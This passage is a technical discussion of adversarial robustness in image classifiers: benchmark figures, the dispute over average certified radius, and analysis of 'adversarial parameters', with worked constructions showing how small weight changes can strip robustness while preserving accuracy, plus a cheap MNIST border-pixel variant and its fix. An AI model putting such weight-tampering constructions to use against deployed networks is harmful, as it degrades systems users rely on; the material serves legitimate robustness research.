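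Using different attacks helps because they fail for different reasons. Gradient masking hampers PGD and FAB, but Square Attack uses no gradient. The suite also has fixed settings and automatically checks whether its searches have converged, so a researcher is less likely to run a weak attack by accident. Withstanding all four attacks still doesn't prove that an input is robust. A defence may resist them but fail against a fifth designed for it, so RobustBench also accepts outside evaluations with attacks adapted to a particular defence.

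To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three attacks instead of four and a fixed quarter of the test images. These shortcuts gave adversarial accuracies about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's for the same networks. A quarter of CIFAR-10's test set is 2,500 images, and an accuracy near 50% measured on that many images has a standard error of one percentage point from sampling alone, so either shortcut could explain the gap.

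The best CIFAR-10 figure at 8/255 in the L∞ norm is 75.28% under AutoAttack, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a comparison based on the RobustBench leaderboard. It belongs to a very large network, a WideResNet-94-16 with a modification named MeanSparse, which labels 93.6% of unmodified test images correctly. About 6% of the images therefore have a radius of zero, at least another 18% have a positive radius below 8/255, and at most 75% have a radius of 8/255 or more. How far beyond 8/255 those radii extend, a single figure can't show. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks another WideResNet-94-16 first, which may reflect an earlier state of the leaderboard.)

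Typical networks are well behind. Bunzel averages the results for every adversarially trained network in four RobustBench categories:

| Dataset | Input budget | Networks | Mean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

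The two CIFAR-10 rows use different norms, so they are points on different curves, and the higher figure in the L2 row does not mean that those networks are more robust. Robustness also lowers ordinary accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 network trained without regard to attacks gets 99.5%, nearly 6 points more than the most robust one.

### The case for averaging certified radii

Researchers who work on certificates have argued openly about whether to summarise the curve by its area. Their dispute concerns randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share p_A of the copies gets the winning label, the smoothed classifier keeps the label for every change with an L2 norm below

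R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 at 0.9 and about 3.09 at 0.999. Researchers estimate p_A from N noisy copies and use a cautious lower bound on it in the formula. With the usual N of 100,000, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if every copy gets the same label. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to that many copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

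The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of R over a test set, with inputs the network misclassifies counted as zero. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) adopted it in *MACER* because certified accuracy depends on the radius at which it is measured, so two networks are hard to compare unless one has the higher certified accuracy at every radius. Their own results on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 show this difficulty. Their training method had a higher certified accuracy than an earlier method based on adversarial training at radius 0 (81% compared with 74%) and radius 0.5 (59% compared with 57%), but a lower one at radius 0.75 (43% compared with 47%). ACR allows a comparison without choosing a radius, and their method had the higher ACR, at 0.556 compared with 0.538.

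### The case against

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using the ACR. They begin with a classifier that outputs the same class for every input. Noise never changes the output, so p_A is exactly 1 and only the number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. With enough copies, the classifier's ACR exceeds any chosen value, even though it is wrong on every input from the other classes.

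They compare this classifier with one that has p_A = 0.9 on every input and is always right. The two classes are equally common, σ is 1, and the lower bound on p_A holds with 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies per input | ACR, always the same class | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking flips twice, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier always ranks higher. As with networks A and B, one classifier has a large radius on half of the inputs and the other has a modest radius on all of them, but here the order depends on how much computation the tester is willing to use.

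Their other theoretical objection is that Φ⁻¹ becomes very steep near 1. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. On a hard input, p_A would have to rise from 0 to 0.76 to add as much to the average, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 would add nothing. A training method can therefore gain more ACR by pushing p_A closer to 1 on easy inputs than by raising it on hard ones.

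Sun and colleagues then tested whether this had happened. On CIFAR-10, networks from the methods with the best ACR had more inputs with p_A close to 0, and more with p_A close to 1, than networks trained simply on noisy images. To see how far they could take the neglect of hard inputs, they modified the simple training in three ways. After a warm-up period, they discarded every training image with a low p_A. They showed the remaining images more often if their certified radius was larger. They replaced some of the random noise with noise of the same length that made the network fail.

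With σ = 0.5, the recipe reached an ACR of 0.760, compared with 0.757 for the best published method and 0.562 for simple training. With σ = 1, the three figures were 0.844, 0.815 and 0.534. On ImageNet the recipe did not set a record, but it achieved 85% to 97% of the best methods' gain over simple training. The curves show that the gain came from larger radii. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 1.75 was 23.0%, up from 4.8% with simple training, while at radius 0 it was 59.3%, down from 68.7%.

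The experiment shows that a method can reach a record ACR while ignoring hard training images. It is weaker evidence that ignoring them causes the harm. When Sun and colleagues applied only the discarding step at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy rose at every radius they list, including from 65.7% to 68.4% at radius 0. Accuracy at radius 0 fell below that of the simple training only when they added the deliberately chosen noise. At σ = 1, however, discarding alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 by almost 5 points.

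They also concede that the field has made progress, since the newer methods certify more inputs at large radii. But they object that a rise in the ACR does not show what was sacrificed to achieve it. Of the 13 conference papers they reviewed from 2020 to 2024, seven claimed the best results based on the ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

### Keeping the average beside the curve

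As a replacement, Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the distribution of p_A when the number of noisy copies varies. One network is then better than another if its curve is higher everywhere. This criterion is sound, but it cannot rank networks whose curves cross, as Sun and colleagues' own curves do. The same problem led Zhai and colleagues to use the average.

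Some later papers use both certified accuracy and the average certified radius (ACR). Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, claim the best results on both. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines how much certified accuracy drops when a tester uses fewer noisy copies. Since the drop depends on the chosen radius, the model and the dataset, the paper finds no general rule for a single radius and instead proves one for the average over a range of thresholds. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports certified accuracy at particular radii but selects one σ for each method by either the smallest error or the area under the certified accuracy curve, which is an average certified radius. Using this average to choose σ seems easier to defend than using it to decide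 which method is best, at least when readers can also see the curve.

Only part of the criticism applies to networks without smoothing, because the steepness of Φ⁻¹ and the dependence on N are specific to smoothing. The constant classifier is still a problem for any mean radius. On ten equally common classes, it has an infinite radius on a tenth of the inputs and therefore an infinite mean. A simple fix is to compute the area only up to the largest budget of interest, which is equivalent to capping every radius at that budget. With a cap of 16/255, the constant classifier scores 1.6 in units of 1/255, compared with 4.5 for network A and 7 for network B. The same cap would also limit the effect of outliers on the linearised radius. In the earlier example with one absurd value of 500, it would bring the average back from 0.07 to 0.02.

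## Adversarial parameters and the adversarial rate

Yu and colleagues assess a change to the weights by computing adversarial accuracy or the average radius before and after it. They then combine the loss of robustness with any loss of accuracy into a score between 0 and 1, called the adversarial rate.

### Three conditions

The rate grades adversarial parameters. In the 2022 definition, new weights θ_a are adversarial parameters for the trained weights θ if they meet three conditions:

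- The change is small, for instance ‖θ_a − θ‖∞ ≤ γ for a small weight budget γ.
- The accuracy is almost the same with θ_a as with θ.
- The network is much less robust with θ_a than with θ.

The limits on size and accuracy make the attack hard to notice, and the loss of robustness makes the network less safe.

The accuracy condition covers only the share of correct labels. Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 images correctly. If a weight change makes it mislabel ten of those 80 and correctly label ten of the other 20, its accuracy is still 80%, although 20 labels have changed. A user could detect this by comparing the new labels with the old ones, but not by checking accuracy alone.

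Yu and colleagues use "much less robust" to mean that the network has more adversarial examples. These can't simply be counted, because an image with one adversarial example normally has infinitely many, if we ignore the rounding of pixels to 256 grey levels. The scores change continuously with the input, so if a wrong class clearly scores highest at one modified input, it also scores highest at every input close enough to that one.

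The robustness condition is therefore not fully defined until someone chooses a measure of robustness, such as the robustness radius or adversarial accuracy. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, propose another measure, sparsity, which reflects how hard it is to find a harmful change around an input. They use it to detect robustness gains that do not affect accuracy. A weight change could also surround an image with many more adversarial examples without bringing the nearest one closer, which would make the network less robust by sparsity but not by the radius or adversarial accuracy.

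Yu and colleagues' definition of the adversarial rate works with any robustness measure, and they accept that they need to choose among them. They use adversarial accuracy and the average linearised radius.

### The score

Let Acc(θ) be the accuracy and R(θ) the chosen measure of robustness. The share of accuracy that the network keeps is κ = Acc(θ_a)/Acc(θ), and the share of robustness it keeps is ρ = R(θ_a)/R(θ). The definition is

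adversarial rate = min{κ, 1} · (1 − min{ρ, 1}).

If accuracy falls from 90% to 81% and adversarial accuracy from 50% to 20%, then κ is 0.9, ρ is 0.4 and the rate is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Yu and colleagues call an attack with a rate of 1 perfect, because it leaves accuracy unchanged and reduces adversarial accuracy to zero.

In the abstract of the 2023 conference version, Yu and colleagues claim to prove that "nearly perfect adversarial parameters" exist under both the L∞ and L0 norms. "Nearly perfect" presumably means an adversarial rate close to 1. The 2022 theorems limit the weight change only in the L∞ norm, and L0 is covered only in the experiments. The 2023 abstract also specifies that the lost robustness is against adversarial examples, but it gives no formula for the rate.

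Capping both shares at 1 keeps the rate between 0 and 1. The cap on κ is needed because a weight attack can raise accuracy. One attack on ResNet56 raised accuracy from 83% to 87% while adversarial accuracy fell from 49% to 1%. The rate for this attack is 0.98, but without the cap it would have been 1.03. The cap on ρ prevents a negative rate when a weight change makes the network more robust. A change that doubles the robustness therefore gets a rate of 0, the same as one that leaves it unchanged.

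### The accuracy floor

Multiplying by κ is only a mild penalty for lost accuracy. Mislabelling an input also reduces its radius to zero, so a weight change that only causes mislabelling lowers robustness too. For example, VGG19 started with an accuracy of 80% and an adversarial accuracy of 45%. Suppose a weight change made it mislabel the 45% of inputs that had withstood the attack and did not affect the others. Accuracy would fall to 35% and adversarial accuracy to zero, giving a rate of 0.44, even though none of the inputs still labelled correctly would be easier to fool than before.

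Yu and colleagues therefore suggest a minimum for κ and treat an attack below it as failed. In their experiments the minimum is 90%, so VGG19 must keep at least 72% accuracy. Mislabelling alone can then lower its adversarial accuracy by at most 8 points, which gives a rate of 0.9 × (1 − 37/45) = 0.16. The minimum removes most of the problem, but a rate below about 0.16 on this network could still come entirely from wrong labels on unmodified images.

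A floor of 90% is also quite generous to the attacker. A user who expects an accuracy of 80% and tests 1,000 labelled images should get a result within about 2.5 points of it 95% of the time, so a result at the floor, 72%, would be suspicious. With only 100 images, the margin is about 8 points, and the same drop could be due to chance. A sensible floor therefore depends on how many labelled images the user has.

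Yu and colleagues do not apply the floor consistently. One weight change cut ResNet56's accuracy from 83% to 72%, which is 87% of the original, but they list its adversarial rate as 0.71 and do not mark the attack as failed.

### Why a product and not a ratio

Yu and colleagues search for adversarial parameters by maximising accuracy divided by robustness. The matching score would be κ/ρ. They say this score is possible, but they prefer a product, the adversarial rate, because its best value is 1, which makes the quality of an attack easier to see. The ratio has no upper limit. If an attack keeps all the accuracy, reducing ρ from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles the ratio from 50 to 100 but raises the rate only from 0.98 to 0.99.

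The product also favours attacks that are harder to notice. Suppose one attack keeps all the accuracy and a tenth of the robustness, while another keeps 60% of the accuracy and 3% of the robustness. The ratio is 10 for the first and 20 for the second, but the rates are 0.90 and 0.58. Almost any user would notice the loss of 40% of the accuracy, so ranking the attacks by rate makes more sense, even without a floor. One drawback is that a search for the highest ratio may not find the weights with the highest rate.

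### One network, two verdicts

The choice of measure can decide whether a weight change counts as an attack. Suppose a trained network labels ten inputs correctly. In units of 1/255, five of the inputs have a robustness radius of 9 and the other five have a radius of 40. Weight change P lowers only the radii of 9, to 7, while weight change Q lowers only the radii of 40, to 9. Both changes are within the weight budget and neither affects any label on the unmodified inputs, so κ is 1 and the adversarial rate is the share of robustness lost.

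| Weights | Radii | Adversarial accuracy at ε = 8 | Mean radius | Rate by adversarial accuracy | Rate by mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | five 9s, five 40s | 100% | 24.5 | | |
| After P | five 7s, five 40s | 50% | 23.5 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| After Q | ten 9s | 100% | 9 | 0 | 0.63 |

P is a serious attack as measured by adversarial accuracy but has almost no effect on the mean radius, while Q leaves adversarial accuracy unchanged but removes most of the robustness measured by the mean radius.

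Changing the input budget can also reverse the result. At a budget of 10 instead of 8, the trained network withstands attacks on five inputs. It withstands attacks on the same five after P, so P's rate is 0. After Q, it fails on all ten inputs, so Q's rate is 1 and Q is a perfect attack.

| Input budget ε (units of 1/255) | Rate of P | Rate of Q |
|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 7 | 0 | 0 |
| above 7, up to 9 | 0.5 | 0 |
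| above 9, up to 40 | 0 | 1 |
| above 40 | undefined | undefined |

Above 40, the trained network has an adversarial accuracy of zero, so ρ would be zero divided by zero.

The rate by mean radius is a weighted average of the rates at all these budgets. If accuracy is unchanged and adversarial accuracy doesn't rise at any budget, the area formula for the mean radius gives

1 − E[r(x; θ_a)] / E[r(x; θ)] = ∫ A(θ; ε) · (1 − A(θ_a; ε)/A(θ; ε)) dε / ∫ A(θ; ε) dε,

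where both integrals run over the budgets at which A(θ; ε) is positive. Each budget's weight is the adversarial accuracy that the trained network had there. For Q, the budgets up to 9 have a total weight of 9 × 1 = 9 and a rate of 0. The budgets from 9 to 40 have a total weight of 31 × 0.5 = 15.5 and a rate of 1. The average is 15.5/24.5 = 0.63, as in the table.

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so a high rate by mean radius guarantees an equally high rate by adversarial accuracy at some budget, though perhaps not the one researchers test. But a parameter can have a high rate by adversarial accuracy at one budget and a low rate by mean radius. P, for example, has a rate of 0.5 at ε = 8 but hardly affects the mean radius, because it only matters for budgets between 7 and 9.

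For an attacker who can change each pixel by 8 grey levels, P is clearly more harmful than Q. Q matters to a user who doesn't know the attacker's budget, though a change of 40 grey levels may be visible anyway. Capping every radius at 16, as suggested earlier for the constant classifier, gives P a rate of 0.08 and Q a rate of 0.28. The gap is smaller, but Q still looks worse by the mean.

The example uses exact radii, but Yu and colleagues average linearised radii, so their second rate can also change when the true radii stay the same. The two rates sometimes differ in practice. One change to ResNet56 scored 0.45 by adversarial accuracy and 0 by the average linearised radius.

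### Limits of a relative score

The rate depends only on the share of robustness lost, so it doesn't measure how much is left. Suppose a weight change cuts one network's adversarial accuracy from 75% to 30% and another's from 5% to 2%. If neither network loses any clean accuracy, both changes have a rate of 0.6, even though the first network's remaining 30% is six times the second's original 5%.

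A network with little robustness to lose can also easily produce a high rate. If adversarial accuracy falls from 2% to 0%, the rate is 1, although 98% of the inputs were already mislabelled or open to attack. Small starting values also make the rate noisy. On 500 test images, an adversarial accuracy of 2% means that ten images are classified correctly and withstand attack. If only five still do after the weights change, the rate is 0.5, based on a loss of five images. The rate is therefore most informative for networks that started out fairly robust, and readers need the adversarial accuracy before and after the change alongside it. Yu and colleagues give both values in their main results.

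Errors in measuring adversarial accuracy also affect the rate. A rate computed from two PGD results divides one upper bound by another, so it may be too high or too low. Suppose the true adversarial accuracy is 30% before a weight change and 20% afterwards. If PGD misses some adversarial examples before the change and gives 45%, but correctly gives 20% afterwards, the measured rate is 0.56 instead of 0.33. This could happen if the weight change removed some gradient masking. As with the radius, a certificate for the trained weights would avoid this error.

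The rate also doesn't determine whether particular weights are adversarial parameters. Yu and colleagues define it for weights that already meet the three conditions, and they set no minimum rate for "much less robust". They also compute it for random weight changes, some of which have low but positive rates. A claim that adversarial parameters exist near a network is therefore definite only if it includes a robustness measure, a rate and, for adversarial accuracy, an ε.

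The adversarial rate must also be reported with its weight budget, which does not appear in the formula. Two attacks can both have a rate of 0.5 even if one changes every weight by up to 1% and the other by up to 10%. By contrast, Evans and Tanner's measure, the smallest change that flips a label, is itself a size of weight change. They calculate it from a limit on how quickly the margin can fall as the weights change.

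### One input or one class

An attacker may only care about certain inputs, so Yu and colleagues also define adversarial parameters for a single input x₀. The changed network must label x₀ correctly but have an adversarial example within ε of it. The adversarial rate is 1 − min{ρ, 1}, where ρ is the robustness radius at x₀ after the change divided by the radius before it. If the radius falls from 0.020 to 0.004, the rate is 0.8. This definition doesn't require the network to keep its accuracy on other inputs, so an attack could have a high adversarial rate and still be obvious to anyone who tests the network.

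In the single-class version, the attacker tries to destroy the robustness of one chosen class while keeping the overall accuracy and the robustness of all other classes. The adversarial rate is the product of three capped terms: the share of accuracy kept, the share of robustness kept on the other classes, and one minus the share of robustness kept on the chosen class.

The single-class formula is flawed because it divides the chosen class's adversarial accuracy after the change by the whole network's adversarial accuracy before it. Suppose a network has ten equally common classes and an overall adversarial accuracy of 45%, but only 20% on cats. The other classes then average about 48%, so their share is capped at 1. With "cat" as the chosen class, the rate is 1 − 20/45 = 0.56 even if no weights have changed. Dividing by the cats' own starting accuracy of 20% would give the correct rate of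 0.

Another variant, direct adversarial parameters, targets the chosen class's accuracy instead of its robustness. Yu and colleagues compare it to the fault attacks of 2017 and 2019, except that it also aims to keep the other classes robust.

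## Existence proofs for wide networks with one hidden layer

Yu and colleagues proved in 2022 that adversarial parameters exist near a trained network if the network is large enough and meets some conditions on its weights and data. Two of their theorems concern width. They apply to networks with one hidden layer,

f(x; θ) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

with n inputs, h hidden units and m classes. Theorem 4.1 is about one input and its robustness radius, and Theorem 4.2 is about a distribution of inputs and adversarial accuracy. Both proofs construct the new weights explicitly. They use the trick from the toy classifier, a weight change that cancels out on the original image but not on a nearby one. In a wide network the attacker can repeat this in every hidden unit, so thousands of small effects add up.

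### One input

Suppose the network labels an image x₀ correctly. Theorem 4.1 has three conditions:

- No two class scores differ by G or more at any input within an L∞ distance a of x₀. (The paper's letter for G is A, which already stands for adversarial accuracy here.)
- For every pair of classes, each hidden unit's two output weights differ by more than c.
- At x₀, at least a share η of the hidden units output more than b.

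Then for any input budget ε below a and any weight budget γ, a width of

h > 2G / ( min{εγ(n − 1), b} · c · η )

is enough. Some set of weights within γ of the trained ones, in the L∞ norm, still gives x₀ the correct label but mislabels an input within ε of it.

To construct these weights, the attacker first needs a direction v, a list of n numbers between −1 and 1, that is orthogonal to x₀. This means that the products of v's entries with the matching pixels of x₀ add up to zero. One way to find v is to split the pixels into two groups whose total brightness is as equal as possible, assign +1 to one group and −1 to the other, and then adjust a single entry to make the sum exactly zero. For three pixels of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the best split groups the first two, and v = (1/3, 1, −1) gives 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0. All entries but one are ±1, so v·v, the sum of their squares, is at least n − 1, or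 783 for a 784-pixel image.

The attacker then picks a wrong class and changes W₁. Each hidden unit has its own row of n weights in W₁. If the unit's output weight is larger for the wrong class than for the correct one, the attacker adds γv to its row, and otherwise subtracts γv. No weight moves by more than γ. On x₀, each unit's input changes by ±γ(v·x₀), which is zero, so every score stays the same.

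At the nearby input x₀ + εv, the extra input to each unit is ±εγ(v·v), which is at least εγ(n − 1) in size. It is positive for units that favour the wrong class and negative for units that favour the correct class, so every unit whose output changes lowers the margin. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the extra input is about 0.783. A unit that would otherwise output 1 then outputs either 1.783 or 0.217, and if its two output weights differ by 0.01, the margin drops by 0.00783 in both cases. About 1,280 such units are enough to remove a margin of 10. If the attacker had chosen the signs at random, their effects would mostly have cancelled, with a typical total of only 0.28.

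A unit's output cannot fall below zero, so a unit that outputs more than b is only certain to change by the smaller of εγ(n − 1) and b. The third condition counts the units that are active at x₀, but some of these may be inactive at x₀ + εv, so the attacker chooses between v and −v. A unit's outputs at x₀ + εv and x₀ − εv add up to at least twice its output at x₀, so a unit above b at x₀ is also above b at one of the two points. Therefore, one of the two directions keeps at least half of these units, ηh/2, above b. The margin then falls by at least c · (ηh/2) · min{εγ(n − 1), b}, which the width condition makes larger than G.

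For an MNIST image with n = 784, plausible round numbers are G = 10, b = 0.5, c = 0.01, η = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. The minimum is then 0.5, because 0.783 is above the cap, and the condition is

h > 20 / (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.3) ≈ 13,333.

A network of about 13,000 hidden units has some 10.6 million weights, which is easy to build.

### A distribution of inputs

Theorem 4.2 requires the first and third conditions for every normal input instead of just x₀. It also adds a fourth condition, that the set of normal inputs has a dimension lower than n − m. The attacker can then find m vectors with an L2 norm of 1, one for each class, that are orthogonal to each other and to every normal input.

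For each class, the attacker again picks a wrong class (the proof uses the next one in the list) and sets the signs as before. Each row of W₁ now receives m additions, so Yu and colleagues divide each one by m to stay within γ. (Their printed proof has the signs reversed, which would raise the margin, but this is easy to fix.) The additions have no effect on any normal input, so accuracy does not change. To fool the network on a photograph of a cat, the attacker moves the photograph along the cat direction, where the additions for the other classes have no effect.

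The proof guarantees failure for only half of the inputs because Theorem 4.2 uses one direction, v or −v, for a whole class. For a single image, the attacker can choose whichever direction keeps enough units active. In a class such as cats, v may work for some images and −v for others. One of the two must work for at least half of the cat images, and the same is true for every other class, so at least half of all inputs have an adversarial example within ε.

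The width condition is now

h > 2G / ( min{εγ/m, b} · c · η ),

which for the same numbers is 20 / (0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.3), or about 67 million hidden units. Such a network would have 53 billion weights, all to classify small images of digits.

The second theorem requires a much wider network for two reasons. In the first proof, nearly every entry of v was ±1, so v·v was at least 783. In the second, v·v is 1, so the entries are typically about 0.04 and the attacker uses only a small part of both budgets. Sharing the weight budget among ten classes reduces the extra input per unit by another factor of 10. Together, these changes reduce it from 0.783 to 0.0001. The required width rises by a factor of 5,000 rather than 7,830 because the cap of 0.5 had already limited the first theorem.

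| Input budget ε | Weight budget γ | Width for one input | Width for a distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 13,000 | 6.7 million |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 13,000 | 67 million |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 85,000 | 667 million |
| 8/255 | 0.01 | 27,000 | 213 million |

The cap is also why raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 does not help in the first theorem. This proof does not cover networks with fewer than 13,000 hidden units, whatever the weight budget. Solving the formula for γ gives a sufficient weight budget of 0.0043 at a width of 20,000 and ε = 0.1.

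### Getting from half to all

The limit of one half seems to come from the method of proof. Yu and colleagues do not make the following argument, but it needs only one more condition. Moving an image by ε along a direction of length 1 changes a unit's input by at most ε times the L2 norm of that unit's row of weights. If this norm is below about 5, the change at ε = 0.1 is below 0.5. A unit that output more than 0.5 on the original image then stays active in both directions, so the attacker no longer has to choose between them.

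This condition is mild. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) uses the standard random starting weights, with a variance of 1/n, which give rows a length of about 1. Training would have to lengthen the rows about fivefold to break the condition. If the condition holds, every normal input has an adversarial example after the weight change, so adversarial accuracy is zero and the attack is perfect. The width condition also falls by half, to 33 million, because all of the active units now contribute.

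### What the corollaries guarantee

Yu and colleagues turn each theorem into a statement about the adversarial rate. For Theorem 4.2, let s be the adversarial accuracy before the weight change. Afterwards it is at most 0.5 and accuracy is unchanged, so the rate is at least

1 − 0.5/s.

This guarantee is weak. If s is 50% or less, the bound is zero or negative, because the half of the inputs that fail after the change may be the same ones that failed before. Even for a perfectly robust network (s = 100%), the bound is only 0.5. If the theorem applied to the trained networks discussed earlier, the bound would be 0.44 for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network (89%), 0.34 for the best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison (75.28%) and 0.06 for the CIFAR-10 average in that comparison (53.44%). It would guarantee nothing for VGG19 (45%) or ResNet56 (49%). The condition on row lengths would raise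 all of these bounds to 1.

The corollary to Theorem 4.1 has a different problem. According to the corollary, the rate, measured by the robustness radius of x₀, is above 1 − ε/a. The new radius is below ε, but the rate compares it with the old radius, so the result follows only if the old radius was at least a. None of the three conditions ensures this. The bound on score differences holds up to distance a, but a network can change its label many times within that distance without any two scores being far apart.

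For example, suppose the scores always differ by less than 10 anywhere in the space of valid images. Since pixels run from 0 to 1, a can then be 1, and with ε = 0.1 the corollary would give a rate above 0.9. But if the trained network already mislabels an input at distance 0.05 from x₀, the theorem's guarantee of a failing input within 0.1 adds no information, and the true rate could be zero.

Replacing a with the starting radius r₀ and requiring ε to be smaller than r₀ repairs the corollary and gives a rate of at least 1 − ε/r₀. For an image with a starting radius of 8/255, guaranteeing a rate of 0.9 then requires an ε of about 0.003, which raises the required width from 13,000 to about 271,000. A network that wide could still be built. But the repaired corollary has the same practical weakness as the theorem, because it guarantees the result only for x₀, and the accuracy on other images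 may collapse.

### Random output weights

Yu and colleagues argue that most networks satisfy their conditions. They say training usually ends near a local minimum of the loss, so we can treat the weights as random values, which should satisfy the conditions on output weights and active units. This is reasonable for active units, since a hidden unit's output depends on its own row of weights and not on how many other units there are, but it is harder to defend for output weights.

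The number c has to be smaller than every difference between two output weights, across all the hidden units. The more random differences there are, the closer the smallest one is to zero. If the output weights are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the smallest difference for one pair of classes is typically about 1.77σ/h. Doubling the width halves c, and in the width condition the two changes cancel. With the numbers used above, the condition for one input becomes

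0.5 × 0.3 × 1.77σ > 20,

which no longer contains the width at all. It holds only if σ is above 75, an absurd value for an output weight. So if output weights really are random, the theorem as stated says nothing about wide networks in particular.

In practice σ also shrinks with width. Melamed and colleagues note that output weights are usually initialized with a standard deviation of 1/√h, which is 0.0087 at a width of 13,333. The average difference between two output weights is then 0.0098, close to the c = 0.01 assumed in the calculation. But the theorem depends on the smallest difference, which is typically about 0.000001.

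Fortunately, the proof doesn't need the minimum. It adds up the effects of all the active units and then, to get a simple formula, replaces each unit's output-weight difference with the smallest one. Keeping the actual differences avoids the loss, since a few tiny ones hardly affect a sum over thousands of units. If the active units are typical, the margin falls by at least

0.5 × (0.3h/2) × 1.13σ,

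where 1.13σ is the average difference. For σ = 1/√h this is 0.085√h, which still grows without limit as the network gets wider. It passes 10 at about 14,000 hidden units.

The active units might not be typical. In the worst case they are the 15% with the smallest differences, and the fall in the margin is about an eighth as large. But the fall still grows with √h, and a width of about one million is enough. Summing over the active units therefore repairs the first theorem whether or not activity and output weights are related.

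The same repair works for Theorem 4.2, but it requires about 350 billion hidden units. The width must be this large because each unit's extra input is 0.0001 and the total grows only with √h. The existence result still holds for "sufficiently wide" networks, but this version of it doesn't apply to any network that anyone will train.

Both repairs also assume that G stays constant as the network gets wider. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) gives some reason to doubt this. It links greater width to labels that are less stable under attack and to a larger local Lipschitz constant, so scores can change faster near an input. If G grew as fast as √h, extra width would not help the attacker in the repaired proof. However, the proof uses G only to bound the margin at a single modified input, so a bound over the whole neighbourhood may be much stricter than necessary.

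### What "low dimension" has to mean

The fourth condition of Theorem 4.2 requires the normal inputs to have a dimension lower than n − m, which Yu and colleagues call clearly satisfied for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The proof uses directions orthogonal to every normal input, so the dimension must be that of the inputs' linear span, the set of all their weighted sums. Researchers often say that images have a low dimension because a few factors, such as the slant and thickness of a digit, explain most of the variation, but a low-dimensional span is a stronger requirement.

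A curved set can have a low dimension in the first sense but not in the second. The points (t, t², t³) form a one-dimensional curve, but no direction in three-dimensional space is orthogonal to all of them. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel also traces such a path, since the shifted image is not a multiple of the original.

MNIST satisfies the condition, mainly because its images have an empty border. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images, so the span has a dimension of at most 719, well below 774. The dimension is still high, though. According to *Modularity Component Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis* (2015), a subset with only the digits 1, 5 and 7 has 644 positive eigenvalues, so its span has about that dimension.

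CIFAR-10 images have no such border. Each has 3,072 values, so the theorem applies only if their span has a dimension below 3,062. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. *On the Convergence Analysis of Muon* (2025) reports that the singular values of 1,000 sampled images are far more concentrated than those of random noise. The data are therefore close to a low-dimensional subspace, but the theorem requires them to lie exactly in one. The 50,000 training photographs each contain some camera noise and rounding, so their span is almost certainly the full 3,072 dimensions. If so, no direction is orthogonal to all of the images and the proof does not apply.

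The damage may be limited, because adversarial parameters only have to keep the accuracy almost unchanged. An attacker could use the directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary least. If a typical image has a component of 0.01 along such a direction, the weight change affects the clean image about a tenth as much as an image moved by 0.1 along it. If the moved image's margin falls by 10, the clean image's margin might rise or fall by about 1, which would change the labels of some images with small margins. A version of the theorem that allows a small loss of accuracy therefore seems possible, but Yu and colleagues (2022) don't prove one.

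An attacker who knows which images the user will test can avoid changing the scores on them at all. Any 500 CIFAR-10 images span at most 500 dimensions, leaving at least 2,572 directions orthogonal to all of them. If the attacker changes the weights only along those directions, even a careful check of the 500 images would find no difference. The user could detect any damage to accuracy by testing fresh images.

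### A cheaper attack on MNIST

The empty border of MNIST images also allows a much more efficient construction than the general proof, though this one isn't in Yu and colleagues' paper either. The attacker assigns six of the 65 always-black pixels to each of the ten classes. For each hidden unit, the attacker then raises or lowers the weights from each class's six pixels by γ, using the same sign rule as before. Because no two classes share a pixel, the attacker doesn't have to divide the weight budget by ten.

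Normal images are black at all of these pixels, so their scores don't change. The attacker brightens the six pixels for an image's class by ε = 0.1, about 26 grey levels. This adds 6 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.006 to each unit's input, sixty times as much as in the general proof. If the rows of W₁ are short enough for the active units to stay active, every image in the dataset fails at a width of about 560,000, whereas the general proof requires a width of 67 million for half of them to fail. With random output weights at the standard scale, the required width is about 24 million, compared with 350 billion in the general proof.

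The theorem relies on weights like those attached to the empty border in this example, which can take any value without affecting how the network classifies normal images. Setting these 60 weights per unit to zero before using the network would undo the attack without reducing accuracy.

### Fragility without tampering

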